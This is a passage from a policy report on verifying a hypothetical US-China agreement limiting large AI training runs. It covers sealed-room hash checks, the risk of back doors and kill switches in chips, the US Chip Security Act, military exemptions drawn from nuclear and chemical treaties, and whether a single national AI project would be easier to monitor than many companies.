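The checking happens in another sealed room on the site. A Chinese device picks hashes at random, and the United States must supply the data from which they were computed. Three sets of computers, one trusted by the United States, one by China and one by a third party, check that the data matches the hashes. They then re-run the sampled training steps and check that these belong to the declared job. If all three agree, a single short message crosses the site boundary, such as confirmation that every sample matched the declaration. If they disagree, no result leaves the site and the parties investigate.

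After the run, inspectors from both sides check the taps, cables and seals again. The Chinese computers will have handled pieces of a classified model, so the United States would probably insist on wiping or destroying them on site. China would want to examine them for tampering first.

| Information | What the United States sees | What China sees | What the sealed room receives |
|---|---|---|---|
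| Training data, code and weights | Everything | Nothing | Random samples |
| Hashes | All | Only those its recorder is allowed to release | Those chosen for checking |
| Labels linking hashes to jobs | All | Broad categories, if the United States agrees | Details for the samples |
| Result | The full message | The full message | Produces it |

As with the rack inspections, about 300 random checks would very probably catch a host that had falsified 1% of its records, whatever the size of the run. If the declared run had 500,000 steps, each would take about 10^21 operations, and one rack of 72 chips could re-run 300 steps in about 24 days. A rack of slower Chinese chips would need longer. Re-running a step also requires the model's exact state just before it, and saving that state 500,000 times for a model with 10^12 parameters would take at least a million terabytes. It might be more practical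 to choose steps at random shortly after they finish, while the host still has the recent states.

A boundary around the whole cluster also leaves everything inside it unrecorded. A second training run would still require moving data in and results out, but a classified site might use the resulting model without moving it out of the cluster. Inspectors would therefore also want other evidence, such as power readings. Cankaya suggests "memory challenges", in which a device requests randomly chosen pieces of the data that the chips are supposed to be storing and times the responses. A slow response suggests that the data is stored elsewhere.

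### Hidden functions

No military is publicly known to have accepted a verification device on its AI chips under an AI agreement, and no agreement has yet required one to. Militaries could object that the device might contain a back door, show a rival how busy the site is, or let the rival shut the chips down in a war. The device would also contain foreign parts and might break the rules for classified systems. Any one of these objections could be enough for a military to refuse, so each needs an answer.

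China has already publicly raised concerns about back doors in AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence of a back door, and Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

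China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the dispute is weak evidence of what its security officials believed. But it shows how easily a foreign chip can come under suspicion, since the H20 was a commercial product and the lawmakers' proposal was not yet law. A feature that the US government wanted inside Chinese military chips would meet much stronger resistance.

The usual reply is that both sides could inspect an open design and make the device together. Harack and colleagues think this could work for simple devices outside the AI chips, because factories can make them with older, less demanding methods. It would not work for the AI chips themselves, since nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya is more sceptical, noting that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals can both trust,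 but have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. That experience seems to favour having each side bring its own computers and then comparing the answers.

This arrangement still puts Chinese computers in a room with American military secrets. Cankaya accepts that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter. For instance, a malicious computer could deliberately give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would send one bit to China. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties investigate if such faults exceed a set limit.

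A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem, because no foreign computer would need to handle the data. Such proofs are still slow. Proving one pass over 2,048 tokens for a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one chip, although the pass normally takes well under a second. Cankaya keeps the method as a backup in case it improves.

### Remote shutdown

Some proposed devices could shut chips down. Baker and colleagues describe chips that block forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a digital licence. Such chips would make cheating harder, but no military is likely to let a rival withhold licences during a war. In one variant, the host state's own chips issue the licences and the inspecting state only watches. The host would then want spare licensing chips in a secure place, in case someone sabotaged the first ones.

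In a blog post on 5 August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches into chips because they would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, but the security argument applies equally to American military chips.

A device that only reports avoids most of this danger. A glass splitter copies light but cannot stop it, and one-way links can prevent anyone from sending the device commands. The host can also disconnect the device without stopping the chips, though the inspecting state would notice and might suspect cheating.

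Cankaya's system isn't entirely passive, however. It includes "active wardens" on the links between the monitored chips and the rest of the site, which rewrite parts of the traffic to remove hidden messages. The data passes through these wardens, so a faulty or malicious one could interrupt it. A training run might continue for a while, but a military that used the chips for urgent work would probably want a bypass. An agreement could allow one behind a seal, so the host could open it in an emergency but not secretly.

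### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is the closest thing to a legal precedent for monitoring AI chips. It aims to detect chips smuggled to China or other prohibited destinations. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). This cleared the way for adding the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Act was not yet law in early December.

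Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version for the defence bill in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The mechanism could be a regular audit, a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a "ping", in which a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An air-gapped chip can't answer a ping from outside, so a classified site would need an audit or a similar check.

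Huizenga's text has large exemptions for chips inside the United States and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The Commerce Secretary could also waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and other conditions were met. The text says that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But it doesn't ban kill switches, so a Chinese official would find no promise in it that the United States will never ask for one.

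The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it. On 30 November 2026, according to Faisal, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia can reasonably argue that tracking software is not a kill switch, but Beijing may see it as confirming what the regulator alleged in 2025.

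Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Act could still help to verify a later treaty, because it would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make these records compulsory and the audits random, because the committee's version provides only for "periodic" audits. The programme would be small, however, with an estimated need for ten extra staff and $12 million through 2031 (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026).

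The Act's main weakness as a precedent is that it works in one direction. The United States would learn where its exported chips are without China learning anything about clusters in America. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't show what it is computing. The example agreement would require both governments to accept monitoring at home, which the Act avoids imposing on American companies, let alone the American military.

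### Operational tempo

A military might accept that the device has no hidden functions and still worry about what its ordinary reports reveal. If the taps produced more hashes when the site was busy, China could see activity rise before a military operation, even without knowing what the data meant. To prevent this, the taps could send a fixed number of hashes every hour, adding dummy hashes when there were too few real ones. Keeping the hashes in a recorder on the site would be simpler, since China would see only the occasional result.

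The host could also delay its reports, but a delay conflicts with the purpose of the example agreement. The 64,000 chips at this site need about nine days to perform 10^26 operations. With a 30-day delay, the United States could finish three forbidden runs of that size before China had any evidence of the first. With a one-week delay, China would have two days to react, or no time at all if the cluster were larger.

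An alternative is to delay the routine reports and send an alarm immediately if the computers in the sealed room detect evidence of an undeclared run. An honest host would then reveal very little about its tempo, unless there was a false alarm. The parties would have to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm without treating every technical fault as a violation. Cankaya considers this partly a political question and leaves it open.

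### Foreign parts and accreditation

The US and Chinese governments already try to keep each other's electronics out of sensitive places. US law bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei and several other Chinese companies. In 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron. Cankaya's system would require each country to let the other's equipment into its military data centres.

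The tap would also have to pass accreditation. In the United States, a security official has to approve any system that handles classified information, and separate standards cover the rooms that contain it. An official who approved a Chinese-made tap would take a large personal risk for little reward. But these are domestic rules, and a government that wanted an agreement could change them or create a special procedure. Russian officials came to accept the plutonium-measuring prototype, but it would have made only occasional measurements, whereas taps on a data centre would stay connected for months.

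Harack and colleagues advise keeping monitored chips away from other secrets, which would help here too. They also suggest research into data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors could check a container, and the military would then move it to a secret location with the monitoring devices still running. The inspecting state would have to be sure that nobody had opened the container since the inspection.

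Militaries may come to want some of the same technology for their own protection. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), another RAND report, describes facilities that could run trained models and resist the most capable foreign spies. They would use one-way links, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. RAND recommends these facilities for national security work and believes engineers could build them today with proven technology.

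The RAND design covers running models rather than training them, and it isn't meant for treaty verification. But a facility with few external connections and fixed software would have fewer cables to monitor and more predictable traffic. The design also restricts physical access, so adding taps later would mean letting foreign engineers into a military building designed to keep them out. A government that thinks it might one day sign an agreement could include space for splitters and a sealed room in the original plans, and have its security officials approve the whole facility at once.

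## Agreements that exempt military and national security work

Space for monitoring equipment in a military data centre is useful only if the agreement covers military data centres. Several existing agreements and laws exempt military work, and a government that wanted to keep foreigners away from its frontier AI might find it simplest to negotiate an exemption.

### Exemption, separation and special procedures

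An agreement can treat secret work in three main ways. Under full exemption, the rules do not apply to a category such as national security, and the host state usually decides what belongs in it. Under separation, the host state divides its facilities into civilian and military ones, and inspectors may visit only the civilian ones. Under coverage with special procedures, the rules apply to secret work too, but inspectors check it by less intrusive means, such as managed access or a device that reports only a pass or fail.

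Classification matters most under full exemption. Suppose the threshold in the example agreement is 10^26 operations and an American laboratory plans a run twice that size. If the agreement exempted classified work, the United States could avoid declaring the run by classifying it. China could not call this a violation even if it found out. Under separation, classifying the run would change nothing unless the laboratory also moved it to a site on the military list. Under coverage with special procedures, the United States would still have to declare the run, and classification would affect only how inspectors checked it.

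### Weapon states and India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material is going into weapons. The five weapon states it recognises, including the United States and China, accept some safeguards voluntarily. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) traces the American offer to accept safeguards to 1967, when President Johnson said the United States would accept the same safeguards it asked of others, except in its weapons programmes. The offer was meant to show that safeguards put no country's nuclear industry at a commercial disadvantage, and it was critical in persuading Germany and Japan to accept the treaty.

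The United States kept a similar exception in its version of the 1997 model Additional Protocol. Article 1.b lets it exclude activities "with direct national security significance", along with associated places and information. The United States alone decides what qualifies, and the decision is made by the department whose work is in question. The committee adds that the United States will have undeclared nuclear activities even at some sites in its civil programme. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, the government may not declare any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, or open it to IAEA inspection.

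Such a broad exclusion does little harm to the NPT, because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and the treaty allows it to keep them. The committee says the IAEA has little to discover there. The example agreement, by contrast, is meant to reveal the activities of two states, one of which is the United States.

India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. Under a 2006 plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014 in return for access to foreign fuel and technology. The other eight stayed outside safeguards, as did its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium suited to weapons. India alone decides whether a future reactor is civilian, but once a reactor is on the civilian list, India cannot remove it by giving it a military purpose.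 Safeguards on it end only when India and the IAEA agree that it is no longer usable.

Critics of the plan argued that imported fuel for the civilian reactors would free India's own scarce uranium for weapons. Separating AI facilities could have a similar effect. If Chinese companies trained their models on imported chips at inspected sites, more Chinese-made chips would be available for uninspected military sites.

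### Fuel for submarines

The NPT forbids most states to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. Inspectors could hardly check the fuel in a submarine without learning about its reactor and movements. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards while a submarine uses it. The exemption suspends inspections but not the ban, and the state must still promise not to make weapons with the material. It must also agree on an arrangement with the IAEA, report the quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and put it back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has no right to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it.

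No state has yet completed such an arrangement. Australia may be the first, under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with Britain and the United States. Australia's submarines will use weapons-grade uranium, which it will receive inside complete, welded reactor units. In the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), the agency's director general reported that Australia and the agency were still discussing how much notice Australia would give, how long the arrangement would last, when normal safeguards would resume and how to protect classified information. The talks were continuing in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Inspectors have meanwhile visited relevant sites and taken environmental samples.

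China has repeatedly put the Australian programme on the agenda of the IAEA's governing board. Britain, on behalf of the AUKUS partners, called this politically motivated and denied that the partners would bypass the board (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). China and the United States are therefore already arguing about a military exemption whose terms are not yet settled.

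Brazil is building its own submarine and reactor, and the fuel will be low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons without further enrichment. The safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina has a different rule. A Brazilian working paper published by the United Nations explains that under Article 13, "special procedures" for applying safeguards are in force while a submarine uses the nuclear material. That wording is closer to covering the material than to exempting it, but it has not made agreement quicker. Brazil asked for talks in December 2021, according to the IAEA (2024), and told the 2026 NPT review conference that it had been holding regular consultations since 2022. South Korea has now also notified the IAEA that it intends to consult on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

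An AI agreement could copy the accounting in Article 14 by requiring states to report how many chips they withdraw for military use and when they return them. But returned chips would be harder to check than returned uranium. Inspectors can find that uranium is missing if a state has diverted some of it, whereas a chip comes back intact whether the state used it for logistics software or a forbidden training run.

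### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general military exemption. Its members had to declare their stockpiles and weapons factories and destroy them while inspectors watched. Armed forces may still use toxic chemicals for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel, and may test protective equipment against real chemical agents. But each state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes, and international inspectors check facilities that make more than very small amounts of them.

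The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some secret military work but limits its scale and subjects it to inspection. An American law weakens these controls in practice by letting the president refuse a challenge inspection, but it is a domestic law that other members never agreed to.

### Exemptions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. The Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian use, and military systems later used for policing or humanitarian work.

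The Act also has a compute threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 operations in training. This requirement resembles the declarations in the example agreement, but it applies to models that developers place on the EU market. A defence ministry that trained a model for its own use would not be placing it on the market, so it would not have to notify the Commission.

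The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law excludes national defence entirely, so it places no conditions on an army's model. A state also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, such as an intelligence agency's use of a model, but these activities must still respect international law and the state's democratic institutions.

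The two texts show what exemptions governments seek when they negotiate rules on AI, although neither was written to let rival powers check on each other, and neither provides for inspections of another state's data centres. American and Chinese negotiators would probably seek exemptions at least as broad.

### One cluster, two kinds of work

Suppose a company's cluster of 64,000 GB200-generation chips trains a commercial model for 12 hours each day and runs classified government work for the other 12. At the speed assumed earlier, the classified work alone could reach 10^26 operations in about 18 days.

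If the example agreement contained an exclusion like the one in the American Additional Protocol, the United States could keep inspectors out altogether, because the building would be a location associated with national security work. It could also admit them under managed access, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations expects at places that combine unclassified nuclear work with secret activities. Under separation, the cluster would have to be on one list or the other. India's plan kept a facility off the civilian list if it stood within a larger strategic complex, even if its own work was not normally strategic. Under that rule, the commercial run would also go uninspected. Under special procedures, inspectors would check the cluster day and night, but at night they might receive only a report on whether any job had crossed the threshold.

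An exemption that applied only at night would create another loophole. The company could train a single model around the clock for 11 days, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and only half of them would count. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count all the computing that goes into a model, regardless of when it is done or for which customer.

The United States might instead declare 30% of the cluster exempt and open the rest to inspection. It could then hide a forbidden run in the exempt share if that share were large enough to support a run above the threshold.

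| Exempt share | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19,200 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 10% | 6,400 | 90 days | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 640 | 2.5 years | 25 years |

With a threshold of 10^26, a 30% exemption could hide a dozen forbidden runs a year at this site alone. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most capable models take months to train and need a large part of a company's computing power. The exempt part of one cluster might therefore be too small for the largest runs, but 30% of every cluster in the country would be more than enough.

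How the parties measure the quota matters just as much. If it were 30% of the cluster's computing over a year, the government could use all 64,000 chips for 110 days and then none until the next year. It could finish a run of 10^27 operations in 90 of those days. A fixed group of exempt chips would be safer, provided inspectors could confirm that no fast cables connected it to the rest.

Scher and colleagues show how to choose a safer limit on exempt chips. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations and leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the training threshold. With a threshold of 10^26, the same reasoning gives 1,600 H100s, or roughly 800 of the newer chips, which is a little over 1% of this cluster. The chip limit would have to apply to the whole country, since a government with 50 exempt groups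 of that size could try to train one model across them. An allowance this small might be enough for an intelligence agency to run already trained models on secret data, but not for a classified frontier project.

### Whether to exempt military work at all

The main argument for an exemption is that major powers may not join without one. The United States insisted on a national security exclusion in both of its safeguards agreements, and its participation still helped bring in other states. An agreement that covered only commercial training would still be useful while companies do most frontier work, because each government would get notice of the other's commercial runs.

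The argument against an exemption is that it may leave out the activity that most worries the other side, since a rival has more to fear from a secret military model than from a new chatbot. An exemption would also give each government a reason to move its most advanced work into classified programmes, where it would not have to declare anything. If both did so, the agreement would remain in force, but they would learn less from it every year. For the example agreement, this argument seems stronger than the case for an exemption, at least if the exemption has no size limit.

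As a compromise, Harack and colleagues suggest exempting a small number of sites or computing jobs at first and tightening the limit over time. They point out that the number and size of exemptions could reveal how much of a state's computing goes to military AI. Giving both sides the same fixed allowance, whether or not they used it, would reveal less. Scher and colleagues would instead cover military and intelligence data centres from the start, but with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. They acknowledge that other states might find this different treatment unfair.

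States could also reduce the problem by keeping AI chips away from other secrets, as Harack and colleagues advise. An inspector learns little of value from seeing racks of AI chips, but may learn a lot from a glimpse of an advanced weapon or a new industrial machine. Scher and colleagues also propose that states avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. They cite the START treaty, which banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites to make the missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets. But they concede that data centres often mix the two kinds of hardware today, and that separating them might be harder than monitoring them together.

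The cluster with the night shift would have to give up one of its two customers. The government would then need its own chips, which might sit idle for part of the day, and its rival could more easily work out which buildings did military work. In return, inspectors could visit the commercial site without going near a classified programme, and fewer places would need the special procedures.

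## Whether one state project is easier to monitor than many companies

A government that bought its own chips for secret work might also gather most of the country's frontier AI into one project. Inspectors would then deal with one owner and visit a few very large sites, but they would lose much of the information that companies reveal in the ordinary course of business. Whether monitoring would be easier overall depends largely on the chips outside the project.

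### Degrees of state control

Under the lightest form of control, the government buys AI services through a contract that sets rules for guarding model weights. It may also test models before release, but the company decides what to train. Examples include the Pentagon's deals to run commercial models on classified networks and the voluntary testing framework of August 2026.

In a directed partnership, the government also sets goals and decides who gets scarce supplies first, while companies keep their chips and staff. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation mostly fits this model, despite its comparison with the Manhattan Project. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the top priority rating in defence procurement, which would move these companies' orders ahead of other customers'.

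Pooling compute goes further, because it lets one team use several companies' chips for a single training run. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast something close to this in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expected a government-led project, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location, to be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028. As of late 2026, there is no public sign of one.

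The US government might be able to pool compute without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. A president who took most of the available chips this way would in effect ban frontier training outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act could be used this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

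Full ownership is the strongest form of state control, and the "soft nationalization" analysis treats it as a last resort. Frontier laboratories are closely tied to companies worth trillions of dollars, so a takeover would be expensive and meet fierce resistance. According to the analysis, the US government will instead add controls one at a time as its security worries grow. It might place permanent liaison officers in laboratories, then ask for board seats, then require approval for large training runs. So far, events in 2026 fit this forecast better than Aschenbrenner's. In June the Commerce Department used a letter to take two models offline worldwide, without acquiring anything.

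Other critics of Aschenbrenner doubt that governments need even this much control. Jet engines and computers are vital to modern armies, yet private industry makes most of them, and the state keeps only the last few steps secret. That argument is persuasive if AI is a general input like electricity, but weaker if the trained model is itself the military advantage.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but it stresses how uncertain this conclusion is. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.) Another reason, which bears directly on verification, is that if the United States centralised, China might well do the same and try harder to steal American models.

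Neither country has a single national project today. The nearest American equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-assisted research. Leading AI companies have joined as partners, but the mission pools the government's computers, not the companies' much larger clusters, so it is mainly a directed partnership.

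China has more tools for consolidation, but its chips are more scattered. State-backed funds hold small stakes, with board seats, in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Beijing has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on private firms whose AI has defence uses, and announced plans in March to expand this support. According to the Institute for Progress, Beijing also steers demand towards Chinese chips through procurement rules and limits on foreign ones. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that China's domestic chips were divided among many developers and often defective, which made very large training runs difficult. A Chinese project that pooled these chips would therefore change who owns them and could also make possible training runs that no Chinese company could manage alone.

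### Fewer sites and one owner

One argument for consolidation is that inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at a factory gate. Staffing 500 data centres at that level would take 15,000 people, compared with 150 for five very large ones. With so few sites, inspectors could be present all the time, which would help them monitor training runs that may last only weeks.

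With a single state project, the government also cannot blame a company for an undeclared run. It can order every site to install the same seals and monitoring devices, and it can keep one register of chips, which inspectors can compare with the manufacturers' sales records. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a US project include a team to develop technology for verifying future agreements.

A dedicated project might also have fewer unrelated secrets to protect, because its buildings would not serve banks and hospitals. This advantage could be short-lived, because a state project would probably produce useful models long before it reached its final goal. Ministries and companies would want to use those models, and the project's clusters would then hold their secrets too. If the military ran the sites, Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspection would harm the host's security more than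 inspection of a civilian firm would.

### How large a national project could be

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimated what the United States could build by the end of 2027. It assumed that the government would combine the private sector's chips and that spending would match the peak share of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Those peaks were 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy.

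Berg and Ho then projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and arrived at roughly 27 million H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as several.) Running for 100 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10^29 operations, around 500 times as many as the largest known training run at the time. They estimated that this would require 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and thought the government could supply it by giving the project priority over other users.

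Berg and Ho's chip total looks less extravagant now. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the main American cloud companies hold around 16 million H100-equivalents, about 60% of that total, although some of those chips are abroad. The companies reached this level without any national project. A project would add the ability to use the chips together, and Berg and Ho calculate that pooling alone would give the largest American developer four to five times as much compute.

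The power figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 12 gigawatts. The comparison is rough because the Omaha site also contains older chips, but a power draw of either size would be far too large to hide. The budget would also be too large to hide, because at the Apollo program's share of GDP, the project would cost more than twice as much each year as all US intelligence agencies combined.

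A national project is easier to find than a group of companies, but it could break the example agreement much faster because it could use all the chips at once. All 27 million chips working together could perform 10^26 operations in about 77 minutes and 10^27 in about 13 hours. If twenty companies held equal shares of the chips, each would need about 26 hours to reach 10^26 and almost 11 days to reach 10^27. Resident inspectors at a national project would therefore be of little use unless devices were already measuring what the chips did.

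### Gathering chips without owning them

Countries can consolidate chips without consolidating their ownership, as they would under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Each country would also give a joint technical body a register of the chips' types, numbers, locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors confirmed their destruction, so a country could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

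Monitoring starts on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, by the tenth day for those above 1,000 and by the hundredth for those above 100. The smallest may take two years. The largest clusters come first because they could do harm fastest. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit in less than three hours, while one of 100 would need nearly four months.

Existing large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty would therefore reduce the number of sites and create a single register without a state project. A state project would mainly add the power to order compliance, and a government can get much of that power through legislation.

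The host state's own officials would do most of the searching, and Scher and colleagues accept that a government could sabotage its own search. Foreign inspectors would therefore accompany the officials, check samples of sales records and visit places with suspiciously high power use, including aluminium smelters. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programmes will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some stage. This is plausible for chips that Nvidia sold openly, but less so for chips that a state-owned factory might one day deliver directly to a state-owned laboratory.

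### What inspectors would lose

Most public knowledge of American AI infrastructure is a by-product of ordinary business, and a secret state project would cut off many of its sources. Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia chips in use by splitting the company's quarterly revenue among its products, based partly on what executives tell investors, and dividing by estimated prices. It checked the result against Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. For individual sites, analysts also relied on land-use maps and gas-turbine permits, according to 404 Media.

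| What companies reveal | What outsiders learn from it | What remains if the project is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' revenue and product reports | How many chips of each type they sold | National totals, unless the state restricts these reports too |
| Permits and utility filings | A site's location and power supply | Satellite images, and perhaps a leak from the grid operator |
| Products and customers | What the models can do, and how much compute serves users | Almost nothing until someone uses the model openly |
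| Research papers | Methods, and who works on what | A noticeable silence |
| Job advertisements and moves between firms | Which teams are growing | Well-known researchers disappearing from public view |

A halt in publication can suggest that a secret project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, but the missing papers did not show where the laboratories were or how far the work had got. Soviet spies at Los Alamos supplied those details. A single AI project would also give foreign intelligence services one obvious target. Forethought expects such a project's secrets to be harder to steal but the attempts to be more determined, and cannot say which would matter more.

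Suppliers are another partial substitute. Baker and colleagues note that a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips, and that the firms selling them produce documents. A government could swear those firms to secrecy, but each additional firm would add people who might talk.

With many companies, inspectors can also check separate records against one another. If Nvidia reports selling 100,000 chips to a cloud company that reports buying 80,000, someone has to explain the difference. When one government owns both the factory and the cluster, the same officials can write both records. Rival laboratories also have the expertise and motive to notice a competitor's unusual activity, and Forethought points out that a single project would remove these rivals.

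A project that holds most of a country's AI capacity is also an obvious target for attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller lists hardening and concealing facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. A government might therefore bury its clusters for defence even if it intends to keep an agreement. MIRI's scheme worsens this conflict between defence and monitoring. It gathers chips partly so that other states could more easily disable them if a country broke the treaty, which may give the host a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

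States can hide large clusters in ways that few companies would attempt. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a run on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea is technically possible, but only in demanding conditions, and that maintenance might reveal the site. Hardware in mines and other underground spaces would be much easier to maintain. A finished underground site may be easier to detect than an underwater one, but its construction is easier to hide because a state could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering.

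Existing military secrecy can also hide an AI project. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a guarded complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing, with signs of underground construction, could hold a hidden AI campus. This is speculation, since guards and tunnels suit many military purposes. For the same reason, an analyst could not tell from heavy security alone whether such a site contained AI chips.

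State ownership without secrecy removes far less of the evidence available to monitors. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, describes a planned state-owned data centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, with about 80,500 Nvidia chips of types that the United States had restricted. Local authorities had approved the project, and foreign journalists found out about it before it was finished, so in this case a state-owned project left much the same kind of evidence as a private one.

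### Counting the chips outside the project

Suppose a country holds five million chips of the kind the example agreement covers, and the inspecting state's estimate of that total could be off by 10%. The estimate could then miss 500,000 chips, more than enough for the 90-day run of 10^27 operations described earlier, which needs about 320,000. To rule out a hidden cluster of that size, the inspecting state would need an estimate accurate to within 6.4%. It would need far better accuracy to rule out smaller runs or runs on more efficient chips.

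| Forbidden run, over 90 days | Chips needed | Share of five million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations, original assumptions | 320,000 | 6.4% |
| 10^27 operations, same chips using 8-bit numbers | 160,000 | 3.2% |
| 10^27 operations, GB200-generation chips | 64,000 | 1.3% |
| 10^26 operations, GB200-generation chips | 6,400 | 0.13% |

Now suppose the government moves four million of the chips into a national project, and inspectors count every one. It might seem that they have only a million left to worry about, and that a 10% error is now just 100,000 chips. But they do not know that a million are left. They get that figure by subtracting the project's chips from the estimated total:

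chips outside the project = estimated total − chips in the project

Counting the project's chips exactly does not reduce the uncertainty in the estimated total, which is still plus or minus 500,000. Inspectors know only that between 500,000 and 1.5 million chips are elsewhere. If private owners then register a million chips and inspectors confirm them all, up to 500,000 more could still be undeclared.

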